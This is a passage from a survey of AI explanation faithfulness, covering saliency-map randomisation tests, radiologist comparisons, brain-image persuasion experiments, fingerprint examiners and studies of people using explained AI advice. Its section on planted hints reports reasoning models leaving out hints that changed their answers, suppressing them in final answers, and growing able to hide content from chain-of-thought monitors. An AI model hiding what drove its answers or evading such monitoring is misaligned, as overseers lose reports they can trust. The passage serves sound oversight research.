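
### What happens to the map when the model forgets everything

If a network's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, are replaced with random ones, the network can no longer recognise anything, and a map that depends on what it has learned should change completely. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tried this with a network trained to recognise objects in photographs. They randomised its weights in 17 stages, starting with the layers nearest the output, and compared the maps at each stage with the originals. They repeated the test on smaller networks trained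 on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

The gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed as the weights did. Guided Backpropagation failed because its maps stayed almost the same however many of the weights the researchers changed. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the Guided Backpropagation map to get finer detail, failed for the same reason. An earlier warning sign came when Selvaraju and colleagues noticed that Guided Backpropagation produced nearly identical maps for "cat" and "dog" in a photograph of both animals.

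Randomising the weights scrambled the positive and negative signs in the integrated gradients and gradient times input maps almost at once. But the maps still looked much like the originals when the signs were ignored, and the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation.

The two-pixel model shows why. Suppose we replace its weights with random ones and the score becomes −3*x*₁ + *x*₂. The gradient changes from (2, −3) to (−3, 1), so the highlight moves from the second pixel to the first. Gradient times input changes from (1.8, −0.3) to (−2.7, 0.1). The signs flip, but the first pixel still dominates because it is much brighter. In the same way, a bright bird on a dark background can remain visible in the map whatever the model has learned.

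In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images. The networks memorised the wrong labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training images, but did no better than chance on new ones. A method that gives the same map for such a network and a properly trained one cannot be explaining the link between images and labels. The gradient, Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation maps all changed, but Guided Backpropagation's maps still highlighted most of each digit, and someone looking at them could have found them convincing. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could also mistake the maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input for legitimate ones.

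Researchers compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness. Some of the maps closely resembled that output, even though an edge detector uses no trained model.

#### Limits of the test

The randomisation test can reject a method but cannot show that it is faithful. A program that turned the weights into a pattern of random dots would pass, because new weights would produce new dots. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) overlooks this limit. It applied the test to the maps of its own image classifier, found that the maps changed, and took this as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees".

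Whether a method passes can also depend on how researchers measure similarity. Integrated gradients does badly if the measure ignores signs, but well otherwise. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the weight test on eight methods and found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified responded to the random weights. This suggests that the test mainly counts against methods such as Guided Backpropagation, which alter the gradients to get a cleaner picture.

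Similar maps may sometimes be correct. A network with random weights still has the same layers and filters, and these alone can make it respond to edges. If the trained network also relies on edges, an accurate method might give similar maps for both. Adebayo and colleagues accept that such a map may contain some information about the network's design, and they present their tests as a first check, not a final verdict on any method. But an overseer needs to know when a model is going wrong, and can't learn this from a map that looks the same for a working model and a ruined one.

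### Why agreement with radiologists is not faithfulness

Saporta, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2022) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists at locating 10 abnormalities on chest X-rays, and all seven methods did worse. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* reports that Grad-CAM performed best of the seven but still differed significantly from the human benchmark. It also cites Arun and colleagues, who tested eight methods on pneumonia and collapsed lungs and concluded that saliency maps need more scrutiny before doctors use them for high-risk decisions.

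A common score for such a comparison is the area that both the map and the radiologist marked, divided by the total area that either marked. If the radiologist marks 20 square centimetres, the map marks 30, and the two areas overlap by 10, the score is 10/40, or 25%.

A low score can mean that the map misrepresents the model, or that the map is accurate and the model used something other than the disease. In the pneumonia example from the opening section, the model responded to a portable scanner's marker in the corner of the image. A faithful map would highlight the marker and score zero against a radiologist's outline of the cloudy patch. A map that highlighted the cloudiest part of the lung, whatever the model had done, might score well.

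The comparison therefore measures how well the map agrees with experts. It shows that the bright area is a poor guide for a doctor trying to locate disease, but not whether the map, the model or the coarse grid is at fault.

To test whether a map is faithful, researchers have to compare it with the model's behaviour. They can cover one patch of the image at a time and record how far the model's score falls. Selvaraju and colleagues found that, for a photograph of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM's maps closely resembled the results of this slower method, which is some evidence that the maps are faithful.

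The results for chest X-rays are less encouraging. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* started with only the parts of each image that an explanation method had ranked as most important. It then gradually restored the rest and measured how strongly the model still predicted its label. A variant of integrated gradients scored best, at 0.735. Randomly chosen regions scored 0.683, better than Grad-CAM's 0.594, even though the researchers thought Grad-CAM's maps looked more focused. They advise caution about the measure, partly because a related one favoured the focused maps.

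That caution is reasonable because an X-ray with most of its detail removed looks unlike anything in the model's training data, so the model's response to it may be a poor guide to how it handles whole images. Disagreement with people's visual impressions is a much weaker reason to doubt a measure, because people are judging how plausible an explanation looks.

### Testing written reasoning with planted hints

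Researchers can test a language model's written reasoning by adding something to the question that they know will influence the answer, then checking whether the reasoning mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) recounts how Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023. They added features such as a suggested answer, which shifted the models' answers, but the written reasoning gave other reasons and did not mention the added features. They tested older models such as GPT-3.5, which companies had not specifically trained to reason at length before answering.

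Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, describe a model that was asked which culture, once known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash. Without a hint, the model correctly answers "Mississippian". When the question begins with a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is "Hohokam", the model switches to that. One trace includes a remark that Mississippian seems the best fit but that the professor's choice deserves respect. Another includes only the claims that the Hohokam are associated with temple mounds and were known for growing maize and squash. Someone who read only the second trace would not know that the professor's opinion had changed the answer.

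The test considers only questions on which the hint switched the answer. Another language model usually judges whether each trace acknowledges the hint, and the result is

acknowledgement rate = switched answers whose trace acknowledges the hint / all switched answers.

Even perfectly faithful traces might not mention the hint for 100% of switched answers, because answers sometimes change by chance. Chua and Evans found that this happened around 1% to 5% of the time, while their hints switched about 10% to 30% of the reasoning models' answers. If a hint seems to switch 10 answers in 100 but 2 would have changed anyway, faithful traces should mention the hint for only 8 of those 10.

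Models trained to reason at length described the influence of hints much more often than earlier models did. When the hint was the professor's opinion, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, described the hint's influence in its reasoning trace 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's comparable model without this training.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions on academic subjects and graduate-level science. The hints included remarks from a supposed expert, answers hidden in the question's formatting and information presented as improperly obtained. When a hint changed its answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it,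 so length and detail did not show that a trace was complete.

Young then ran a similar test on 12 models whose weights are publicly available, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer, and they changed the model's answer in 10,276 runs. In those runs, the share of explanations that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not consistently acknowledge hints more often.

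All three studies included DeepSeek-R1, but their figures for it are far apart.

| Study | Hint | DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Six kinds combined | 39% |
| Chua and Evans | Professor's opinion | 59% |
| Chua and Evans | Black square beside an answer | 25% |
| Chua and Evans | User asks "Are you sure?" | Near 0% |
| Young | Five kinds combined | 74.8% |

Young suggests that the higher figure comes from more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possibly an updated version of the model. The overall rate also depends on the automatic judge, with one putting it at 69.7% and another at 82.6% on the same 10,276 cases. These figures are therefore hard to use as a general score for how faithful a model is.

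In Young's experiment, how often traces acknowledged an influential hint depended heavily on the kind of hint. They acknowledged 79.4% of influential hints that claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key and 77.7% of those that described what an automatic grader expected, but only 53.9% of the professor's opinions and 35.5% of false reminders that the model had chosen the same answer before. This is a problem for overseers because users often state an opinion or refer to something earlier in the conversation, while stolen answer keys are rare in ordinary use.

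An overseer who reads only the final answer will often miss the hint, even when the reasoning trace mentions it. A rough keyword search found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but in only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young takes this as evidence that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in their answers. But final answers are usually short, and nobody had asked the models to list their influences, so the gap may partly reflect ordinary summarising.

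Models also give unfaithful explanations when questions contain no artificially planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary test questions. A model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, then yes again when asked whether the second is longer than the first, with a different and reasonable-sounding argument each time. The two arguments cannot both be the real basis for the answers. Reasoning models did this less than others but were still not entirely faithful.

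### Does leaving out a hint make a trace unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that these experiments mistake incomplete explanations for unfaithful ones. Every explanation leaves something out, so a trace could describe some of the real reasons for an answer without mentioning the hint.

They therefore tested whether the trace itself affected the answer. In one test, a trace passed if replacing all of it with three dots changed the answer. Of the traces that the hint test had labelled unfaithful, more than 20% passed in many settings, and up to 72% passed in one.

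They also separated two routes by which a hint can influence an answer. The hint can act directly, or it can change the trace, which then changes the answer. Let *p*(question, trace) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer when it has that question and that trace in front of it. Then

direct effect = *p*(question with hint, original trace) − *p*(original question, original trace), and

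indirect effect = *p*(original question, trace written with hint) − *p*(original question, original trace).

Suppose the probability of the hinted answer is 10% with the original question and trace. Adding the hint but keeping the original trace raises it to 40%, a direct effect of 30 percentage points. Keeping the original question but using the trace the model wrote after seeing the hint raises it from 10% to 35%, an indirect effect of 25 points. Part of the hint's effect on the answer then came through the trace, even if the trace never mentioned the hint.

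Zaman and Srivastava found a clear indirect effect for all three small models they tested, on all three sets of questions, when the hint was the professor's opinion. This is good evidence that such traces are not always justifications added after the model has settled on an answer.

In the temple-mound example, the sentence linking the Hohokam with temple mounds may have helped push the model towards its wrong answer. The sentence would then be a real step in the process, but an overseer reading it would still not learn that the professor's opinion had prompted it.

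Zaman and Srivastava also argue that many omissions are due to lack of space. If so, a model that writes several traces for the same question should mention the hint in at least one of them. When the hint was the professor's opinion, one model's chance of doing this rose to nearly 90% over 16 attempts. But an overseer normally reads only one trace, and a model with just a 13% chance of mentioning the hint each time would reach about the same level, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ is 89%. For the small models, extra attempts made little difference with the other two kinds of hint (an answer hidden in formatting and a black square beside an option), so lack of space poorly explains those omissions.

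The automatic judge in these experiments was also unreliable at recognising mentions of the hint. Zaman and Srivastava repeated some of their tests using only traces that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions. They claim only that omitting the hint does not prove a trace is unfaithful, not that all traces are faithful.

### When an incomplete trace is still useful

An overseer may not need a full account of a model's reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from several organisations, argues that people or software can check reasoning traces for signs that a model intends to misbehave. It accepts that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed, as with every other known method of oversight.

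A trace that mentions an improper hint is strong evidence that the answer depends on it, but the absence of a mention is only weak evidence that the answer doesn't. Suppose that 10 of 100 answers depend on such a hint. The traces mention the hint in 4 of those 10 cases, and the overseer flags those 4 answers, along with 2 of the other 90 by mistake. Four of the 6 flagged answers, or 67%, therefore depend on the hint. So do 6 of the 94 unflagged answers, which means that reading the traces lowers the chance that an unflagged answer depends on the hint only from 10% to 6.4%.

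To justify relying on incomplete traces, researchers would have to show that warning signs appear much more often with bad outputs than with good ones, and that an overseer with the trace catches more problems than one who sees only the output. Results from one kind of problem may not carry over to another. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. In Young's own tests, however, all the hints led to wrong answers, and many traces still left them out. Those omissions matter much more to an overseer than omissions of helpful hints.

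*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes monitoring as a chain of five conditions that must all hold, ending with the monitor catching the harm. Monitoring can therefore be unreliable even if each condition usually holds. If each held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold together only 59% of the time.

The argument for reading traces is strongest when a task is so difficult that the model has to write out its working. That condition became harder to rely on in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The accompanying technical report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026),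 adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected. Models can now solve harder problems without written working, and they have become better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links the first of these abilities to improvements in early training, when models learn to predict text, and to some design changes. It links the second to later training by trial and reward and to the use of text written by other models. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect indicators of how well overseers can monitor a model, but expects monitoring through reasoning traces to become harder as models improve. In March 2026, the company had still found it reassuring that models struggled to control what they wrote in their traces (*Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of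 thought, and that's good*).

These tests measure what models can do, which may differ from what they usually do. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, notes that the institute gave no figures for how often models leave things out in ordinary use. Even recent models had difficulty keeping specified content out of very long traces. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

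## Do scientific-looking pictures persuade by themselves? Evidence from courtrooms and brain images

An explanation that reveals little about a model might still persuade people because it looks scientific. Saliency maps are colourful computer-made pictures, like the brain scans that often appear beside news stories about psychology. Psychologists and legal scholars have tested whether brain scans sway readers and mock jurors, and later experiments got very different results from the first ones.

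### The experiments that started the worry

In *Seeing is believing*, McCabe and Castel (2008) gave 156 students three short articles about invented brain studies, each drawing a conclusion that its evidence did not support. One reported that watching television and doing arithmetic both activated the temporal lobe, and concluded that watching television improves mathematical skill. Each student saw one article with a brain image, one with a bar graph of its result and one without a picture. They rated, on a four-point scale, how much they agreed that the scientific reasoning in each article made sense.

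Articles with a brain image received the highest ratings for reasoning. Bar graphs did not raise those ratings, although both kinds of picture made the articles seem better written. In a second experiment, 128 students gave higher ratings to articles with brain images than to articles with a coloured map of brain activity, which was just as complex but looked less like a brain. In a third, 108 students read a real BBC article called "Brain Scans Can Detect Criminals", with or without a brain image. Those who saw the image agreed more with the article's conclusion that brain imaging can be used as a lie detector.

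The effects were 0.26, 0.20 and 0.40 standard deviations, which McCabe and Castel described as not large. The second meets the usual threshold for statistical significance only in a one-sided test. In the television article, the bar graph gave the total activity in the temporal lobe, while the brain image showed where in the lobe the activity was. The article's argument depended on the two tasks using the same part of the brain, so some readers may have had a sensible reason to find the image more convincing.

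Other writers made much stronger claims. *Look Again* (Hook and Farah, 2013) collects examples, including a description of brain imaging as a "fast-acting solvent of critical faculties".

### Why legal scholars feared the same effect on juries

Lawyers were using brain scans in court long before these experiments. *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom* (Aono, Yaffe and Kober, 2019) describes the trial of John Hinckley, who tried to assassinate President Reagan in 1981. Hinckley's lawyers used a brain scan to support their argument that he had schizophrenia, and the court found him not guilty by reason of insanity. A decade later, a New York man named Weinstein admitted killing his wife. His lawyers presented scans of a cyst that they said had disrupted his brain function, and he was later able to plead guilty to manslaughter instead of murder. Neither case shows whether the scans changed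 the outcome. The paper also cites a count by Farahany, according to which neuroscientific or genetic evidence featured in 5% of American murder trials and 25% of death penalty trials by 2012.

The legal worry was that jurors would read more into a brain scan than it showed. Functional magnetic resonance imaging, or fMRI, detects changes in blood oxygen, from which researchers infer brain activity. *Opposing Experts, Relative Judgments, and the Reemergence of the Neuroimage Bias*, a master's thesis (Hafdahl, 2016), recounts the debate. Kulynych warned in 1997 that an fMRI scan is a composite of data that an expert has to interpret, rather than a snapshot of the brain at work. Dumit suggested that experts describe the findings in court without showing the pictures. Feigenson thought it better to show jurors several different images, so that they would examine each more critically.

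Saliency maps invite a similar misunderstanding, because their smooth colours can hide a coarse grid of numbers.

### Larger experiments find little or no effect

Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, wanted to build on McCabe and Castel's finding but had trouble reproducing it. They therefore ran 10 replications, with 1,971 people in total, of the experiment that used the BBC article, which had produced the largest effect. Half of these used a version of the article in which experts criticised its claims, because the image had made more difference to the original participants who read that version.

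When Michael and colleagues pooled their results with the original data, the image raised agreement by an average of 0.07 points on the four-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.14). The original experiment had found a rise of 0.26 points, well above the top of that interval. The pooled rise is equivalent to 7 people in 100 moving one step up the scale, such as from "disagree" to "agree", with nobody else changing their answer, compared with 26 in 100 for the original result.

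The 10 experiments' results ranged from a fall of 0.06 points to a rise of 0.32, and chance could plausibly explain this variation. The largest rise was statistically significant but came from an experiment with only 68 people. A researcher who had run only that experiment could have reported that brain images were powerfully persuasive.

Hook and Farah reached a similar conclusion from three experiments with 988 people. Participants read about research accompanied by brain scans, ordinary photographs or, in two of the experiments, bar charts. In the first experiment, with 180 people, brain scans raised the average rating of how interesting the research seemed to 78 out of 100, from about 70 with either of the other pictures. Ratings of the scientific reasoning did not differ significantly.

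The effect on interest disappeared in the two larger experiments. In the largest, with 614 people, average agreement with the articles' conclusions on a five-point scale was 3.72 with brain scans, 3.74 with photographs and 3.67 with bar charts. Everyone in these experiments saw a picture, so the experiments cannot show whether pictures in general make research more believable. Michael and colleagues included people who saw no picture, and found that having one made little difference.

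### When people can compare

Schweitzer, Baker and Risko (2013), in *Fooled By the Brain*, found no effect of brain images in four experiments but found one in a fifth, in which people could compare different kinds of evidence. Ware, Jones and Schweitzer explain in *Neuroimagery and the Jury* that participants found the first scientific argument they read equally persuasive with or without a brain image. When they read a second argument, people who had seen an image with the first were unimpressed if the second had none, while people who had seen no image with the first were impressed if the second had one.

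This may explain the results of McCabe and Castel's first two experiments, in which each student saw articles with different kinds of picture. It does not explain the result of their third experiment, the one Michael and colleagues repeated, because each person in it read only one article.

Jurors often have to compare experts because both sides in a trial can call them. Hafdahl asked 408 people to read about an assault case in which the defence blamed poor functioning in the defendant's frontal lobe. In some versions, two experts disagreed about the defendant's brain, one showing a scan and the other a graph. Participants were more punitive when the prosecution showed the scan and less punitive when the defence did.

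A second experiment, with 240 people and a civil claim about chronic pain, found a different pattern. Participants were more likely to side with the person claiming to be in pain when either expert showed a brain scan than when both showed graphs, so the scan did not simply help whichever side presented it. Perhaps any picture of the brain made the pain seem more real, but the experiment did not test this.

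If comparison has the same effect on overseers, a heat map may influence them more when only some of a system's outputs have one. The outputs without maps might then seem less credible than if no output had a map. An experiment that shows each participant outputs with and without maps could also exaggerate the effect maps would have in a workplace where every output has one.

### Irrelevant words persuade more than irrelevant pictures

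Another well-known experiment from 2008, by Weisberg and colleagues, used neuroscience text without images. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) describes one of its examples, the curse of knowledge, which is the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. A good explanation gave a reason, which was that people have trouble taking someone else's point of view. A bad one, that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, only restated the finding.

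Some participants read these explanations with an added claim that brain scans had traced the curse to circuits in the frontal lobe. Although the claim did nothing to explain the finding, 81 people with no background in neuroscience and 22 students taking a neuroscience course rated bad explanations higher when the claim was included. The 48 experts did not, and they found good explanations less satisfying with the claim than without it.

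The effect of irrelevant neuroscience has replicated more reliably than the effect of brain images. Michael and colleagues repeated the part of the original experiment that used bad explanations five times. Across the original and repeated experiments, adding irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings of these explanations by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.57). That is about 0.4 standard deviations of individual ratings, compared with roughly 0.1 for the brain image.

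Väth and colleagues ran their own version online with 430 people. Irrelevant neuroscience again raised ratings among those with less expertise, but it did not clearly help bad explanations more than good ones. Participants were also poor at telling the two apart. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated good explanations 0.89 on average and bad ones 0.20, although the bad ones explained nothing. Experts' knowledge seems to have made them resistant to the irrelevant neuroscience, but they were not measurably better than other people at telling good explanations from bad ones.

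The effect also depends on the explanation. In a study by Väth and colleagues, 887 biology and biochemistry students rated explanations of the curse of knowledge in class over several years. On a scale from −2 to 2, the good explanation averaged 0.83 on its own and 0.28 with the irrelevant neuroscience added. Väth and colleagues also cite a broader analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin, which covered 60 experiments with about 13,800 people and found a mild positive effect overall.

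*Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Fernandez-Duque et al., 2015) compared words and pictures in one experiment. Participants saw explanations without neuroscience, with irrelevant neuroscience text, or with both the text and a brain image. The text raised ratings, and the image had no further effect. Michael and colleagues suggest a related explanation for their own results: the BBC article was already full of neuroscience without a picture, so most of the persuasive effect may have come from the text.

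*The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations* (Scurich and Shniderman, 2014) found that people judged the same neuroscience study sound and persuasive when its result matched their existing beliefs, but criticised it when the result went against them. An overseer may likewise find an explanation of an AI's output most convincing when they already agree with the output.

A language model's fluent written explanation is more like this irrelevant neuroscience text than a heat map is.

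### Mock jurors respond to testimony, with or without the picture

Experiments with mock jurors separate the effect of the expert's words from that of the scan in the same way. In one by Schweitzer and Saks, which Aono and colleagues describe, 1,170 people considered an assault case in which the defendant claimed to have a mental disorder. Some read a neurologist's testimony that a scan showed damage to the defendant's frontal lobe, which could make him lose control of his actions. Those who read this testimony and saw the scan were more likely to find him insane, or guilty but mentally ill, than those who had no expert testimony. But the testimony had about the same effect without the picture. Schweitzer and Saks concluded that the neuroscience evidence as a whole influenced jurors, not the image itself.

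Aono and colleagues reviewed experiments that made three comparisons, and looking at only one or two of the comparisons can mislead readers.

| Case | Testimony without scan, compared with no neuroscience testimony | Testimony with scan, compared with no neuroscience testimony | Testimony with scan, compared with testimony alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes, four experiments pooled | No significant change in verdicts | 12% fewer guilty verdicts | No significant difference |
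| Murder, defendant at high risk of future violence | Fewer death sentences | Fewer death sentences | No significant difference |
| Murder, defendant with schizophrenia | Fewer death sentences | No significant change | No significant difference |

Only the last column isolates the effect of the scan. In the top row, only testimony with a scan had a significant effect, and in the bottom row, only testimony without one did. These results don't establish that the scan made the difference in the first case or got in the way in the second, because one result can narrowly pass a test of significance and another narrowly fail it without the two being clearly different.

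None of the experiments in the review found that brain images had a significant effect beyond that of expert testimony, though one compared a scan with a bar graph instead of with testimony alone. Accounts of the study behind the bottom row conflict about another kind of defendant, psychopaths. Ware and colleagues report that brain images made mock jurors less likely to sentence them to death, while Aono and colleagues list no change in death sentences. Schweitzer worked on both the original study and the account by Ware and colleagues. Even if the images did have that effect, it would be an exception.

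The neuroscience testimony itself affected only some decisions. In all three death-penalty studies, it reduced death sentences for at least some defendants. In both studies of insanity defences, jurors who received the testimony with a scan returned more insanity verdicts. The testimony did not consistently change ordinary guilty or not-guilty verdicts, and it rarely affected the length of prison sentences.

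The pooled experiments in the top row also show that an opinion can change without the decision changing. *Neuroimages as evidence in a mens rea defense* (2011) reports that neuroscience evidence was better than evidence from a clinical psychologist at persuading mock jurors that a disorder had weakened the defendant's self-control, but their verdicts did not differ. Experiments on AI explanations show a similar gap between what people say about a system and whether they follow its advice.

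Most of these mock jurors read a written summary of a case, which is a poor substitute for a trial. One study used a video of the expert and found no effect on sentencing from either the testimony or the scan. Real jurors might respond differently, but the experiments give little support to Dumit's proposal to let experts describe scans without showing them. If jurors are persuaded mainly by what the expert says, most of the influence would remain without the picture.

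### Fingerprint examiners and the order of a list

Fingerprint examination is a closer parallel to overseeing AI, because examiners check the output of a machine. An automated fingerprint identification system searches a database for prints similar to one from a crime scene and lists them with the most probable match at the top. An examiner then compares the candidates with the print from the scene and decides whether any of them match.

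Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, added thousands of such lists to the normal casework of 23 examiners. Some lists contained the true match, and the researchers varied its position on the list. The position affected the examiners' work, especially when they spent less time on a comparison. When examiners wrongly declared a match, they were more likely to have chosen a print near the top of the list, sometimes even when the true match was further down.

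The order of the list suggests where the examiner should start looking and what they can expect to find there. But it isn't an explanation, and it can't be faithful or unfaithful in the way a rationale can, because it gives no reason why two prints might match.

Examiners can reasonably pay more attention to the top of the list in ordinary casework, because most true matches appear there. This would not necessarily count as excessive reliance under the definition Guo and colleagues propose. It becomes a problem if the ranking also leads examiners to require less similarity before declaring a match, since they are supposed to check the system independently. Dror and Wertheim noted that no guidelines told examiners how to adjust this requirement when they used such a system.

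By contrast, the system's numerical scores for the matching prints had no effect on the examiners. Position may have mattered when the scores did not because a score adds information about a candidate but does not change the order in which an examiner sees the prints. Examiners may also have found the scores hard to interpret.

Examiners can also judge a fingerprint differently when they see another print next to it. In *Cognitive and Contextual Influences in Determination of Latent Fingerprint Suitability*, Fraser-Mackenzie, Dror and Wertheim (2013) asked examiners whether crime-scene prints were good enough to use in a comparison. Examiners were more inclined to say yes when they saw a non-matching print alongside the crime-scene print than when they saw the crime-scene print alone, even when it was very poor. The second print should have made no difference, because it didn't change the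 quality of the first.

### Decorating a claim and directing attention

A brain image in a news article decorates a claim that the text has already made, so the reader can ignore it and still judge the argument. A heat map on a chest X-ray may decorate the AI's diagnosis in the same way, but it also directs the doctor's attention to a particular part of the X-ray, which is the evidence the doctor has to examine.

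The experiments with brain images mainly tested pictures used as decoration. They are good evidence that a technical-looking picture does not greatly increase belief just by being there, at least when people have nothing to compare it with. But they do not show that heat maps are harmless. *The seductive allure of neuroscience and the science of persuasion*, a commentary in Scientific American, suggests that a brain image's influence probably depends on whether it is central or peripheral to the message and whether the audience is willing and able to think about the message. A heat map is central to the overseer's task because it lies on top of the image they are checking.

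A heat map can change what an overseer finds by directing attention, even if it does not make the AI seem more credible. Suppose every X-ray in a set contains one abnormality, which a doctor without a heat map finds 75% of the time. With a heat map, the doctor looks harder at the highlighted area and less carefully elsewhere, finding 90% of abnormalities inside the area and 60% of those outside it. The map then improves detection overall only if it highlights the area containing the abnormality more than half the time.

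Now suppose the AI diagnoses 80% of the X-rays correctly, and the map highlights the abnormality in 90% of those cases but only 20% of the others.

| | Abnormalities found without a map | Abnormalities found with a map |
|---|---|---|
| AI's diagnosis is right | 75% | 87% |
| AI's diagnosis is wrong | 75% | 66% |
| All X-rays | 75% | 83% |

The doctor finds more abnormalities overall but misses more of them when the AI is wrong, because the doctor has spent less effort on the part of the image where the abnormality is. This can happen even if the doctor doesn't trust the AI and isn't impressed by the map.

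Experts resisted irrelevant neuroscience text because they knew enough to see that it added nothing, but expertise might make a misplaced heat map more convincing. Michael and colleagues speculate that a brain image has little effect on lay readers because they cannot connect it with anything they know. Radiologists can readily think of a medical reason for a highlight on an X-ray, so they may find it more persuasive. Experiments with doctors and boxes drawn on X-rays can test this more directly.

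## Do heat maps and feature lists improve the decisions of ordinary users?

Doctors' time is scarce and expensive, so researchers often test explanations on people recruited online, using tasks that need no training, such as judging reviews or guessing ages. These participants have less at stake than a radiologist, but there are enough of them to measure fairly small effects. In most of these experiments, an AI's recommendation improved people's decisions, and adding a heat map or feature list made little further difference.

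### When people and the AI are about equally accurate

Bansal and colleagues objected that in earlier studies with favourable results, the AI alone would have done better than the people who saw its explanations. Three more of their examples show the same pattern.

| Task | People alone | People with explained AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting someone's income category | 65% right | 73% right | 75% right |
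| Judging the fat content of a meal | 46% right | 74% right | 75% right |
| Predicting house prices | Average error $331,000 | Average error $232,000 | Average error $200,000 |

People may have few chances to correct an AI that is much better than they are, because they would probably get many of the same cases wrong.

Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which the AI and people were about equally accurate. They selected 50 beer reviews and 50 book reviews, and the AI was right on 84% of each set. In pilot tests, people working alone got 87% of the beer reviews and 85% of the book reviews right. A third task used 20 questions from the American law school admission test, on which the AI scored 65% and people 67%. On the review tasks, participants earned an extra bonus only if they got more than 90% right, so they could not earn it by accepting everything the AI suggested.

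About 100 people completed each version of each task. One group worked alone. Another saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, a percentage indicating how likely it was to be right. The remaining groups also saw an explanation. The reviews had coloured highlights, either for the recommended answer only or for both possible answers. An "adaptive" version highlighted both sides only when the AI's confidence was low. Some groups saw phrases that a researcher had picked by hand, to test whether better explanations would help. The law questions came with short written arguments instead, because highlighting does not suit logic questions.

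On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People working with the AI were right 89% of the time when they saw its confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlights for the recommended answer. On all three tasks, people working with the AI did better than either alone, but no explanation made them significantly more accurate than seeing the AI's confidence alone, even when a person had chosen the highlights.

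The explanations had two opposite effects that don't show in the overall scores. People who saw an explanation of the AI's answer did better than people who saw only its confidence when the AI was right, but worse on the beer reviews and the law questions when it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues conclude that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct.

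The book reviews were an exception, because explaining the recommended answer made people about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes were on reviews that people found easy, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed these mistakes and learned to rely on the AI less.

The evidence about the AI's mistakes is also weaker than it looks from the number of participants. Everyone doing a task saw the same items, and the AI was wrong on only 8 reviews in each set and 7 law questions. A few unusually persuasive or unpersuasive explanations could have shaped the result, however many people took part.

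The confidence figure was hard to improve on because most of the AI's errors already had low confidence. In each set of reviews, 7 of the AI's 8 mistakes were among the 25 reviews on which it was less confident, so a participant who read only those 25 carefully could have caught nearly all of the mistakes. Few people seem to have used the explanations for checking. When participants described how they had worked with the AI, about 9% said that explanations helped them skim the text, and about 5% said that they used them to check the AI's reasoning.

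*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) reached a similar result with a two-choice task. It compared people who had no AI, people who saw an AI's predictions, and people who saw the predictions with explanations. Seeing predictions tended to improve decisions, but adding explanations did not improve them further.

### Faulty heat maps on photographs of faces

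If people use heat maps to judge a model, a map that highlights the wrong things should make them more cautious. *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020) tested this by asking 1,058 participants to guess the ages of people in photographs. Some saw an AI's prediction, and some of those also saw a heat map.

All the predictions came from the same model, but three groups saw different heat maps. One group saw that model's own maps, which mostly highlighted the eyes, lines on the face, and the nose and mouth. A second group saw maps from a different model, which the researchers had trained on photographs whose background brightness changed with the person's age. These maps often spread into the background. A third group saw random patches placed away from the face.

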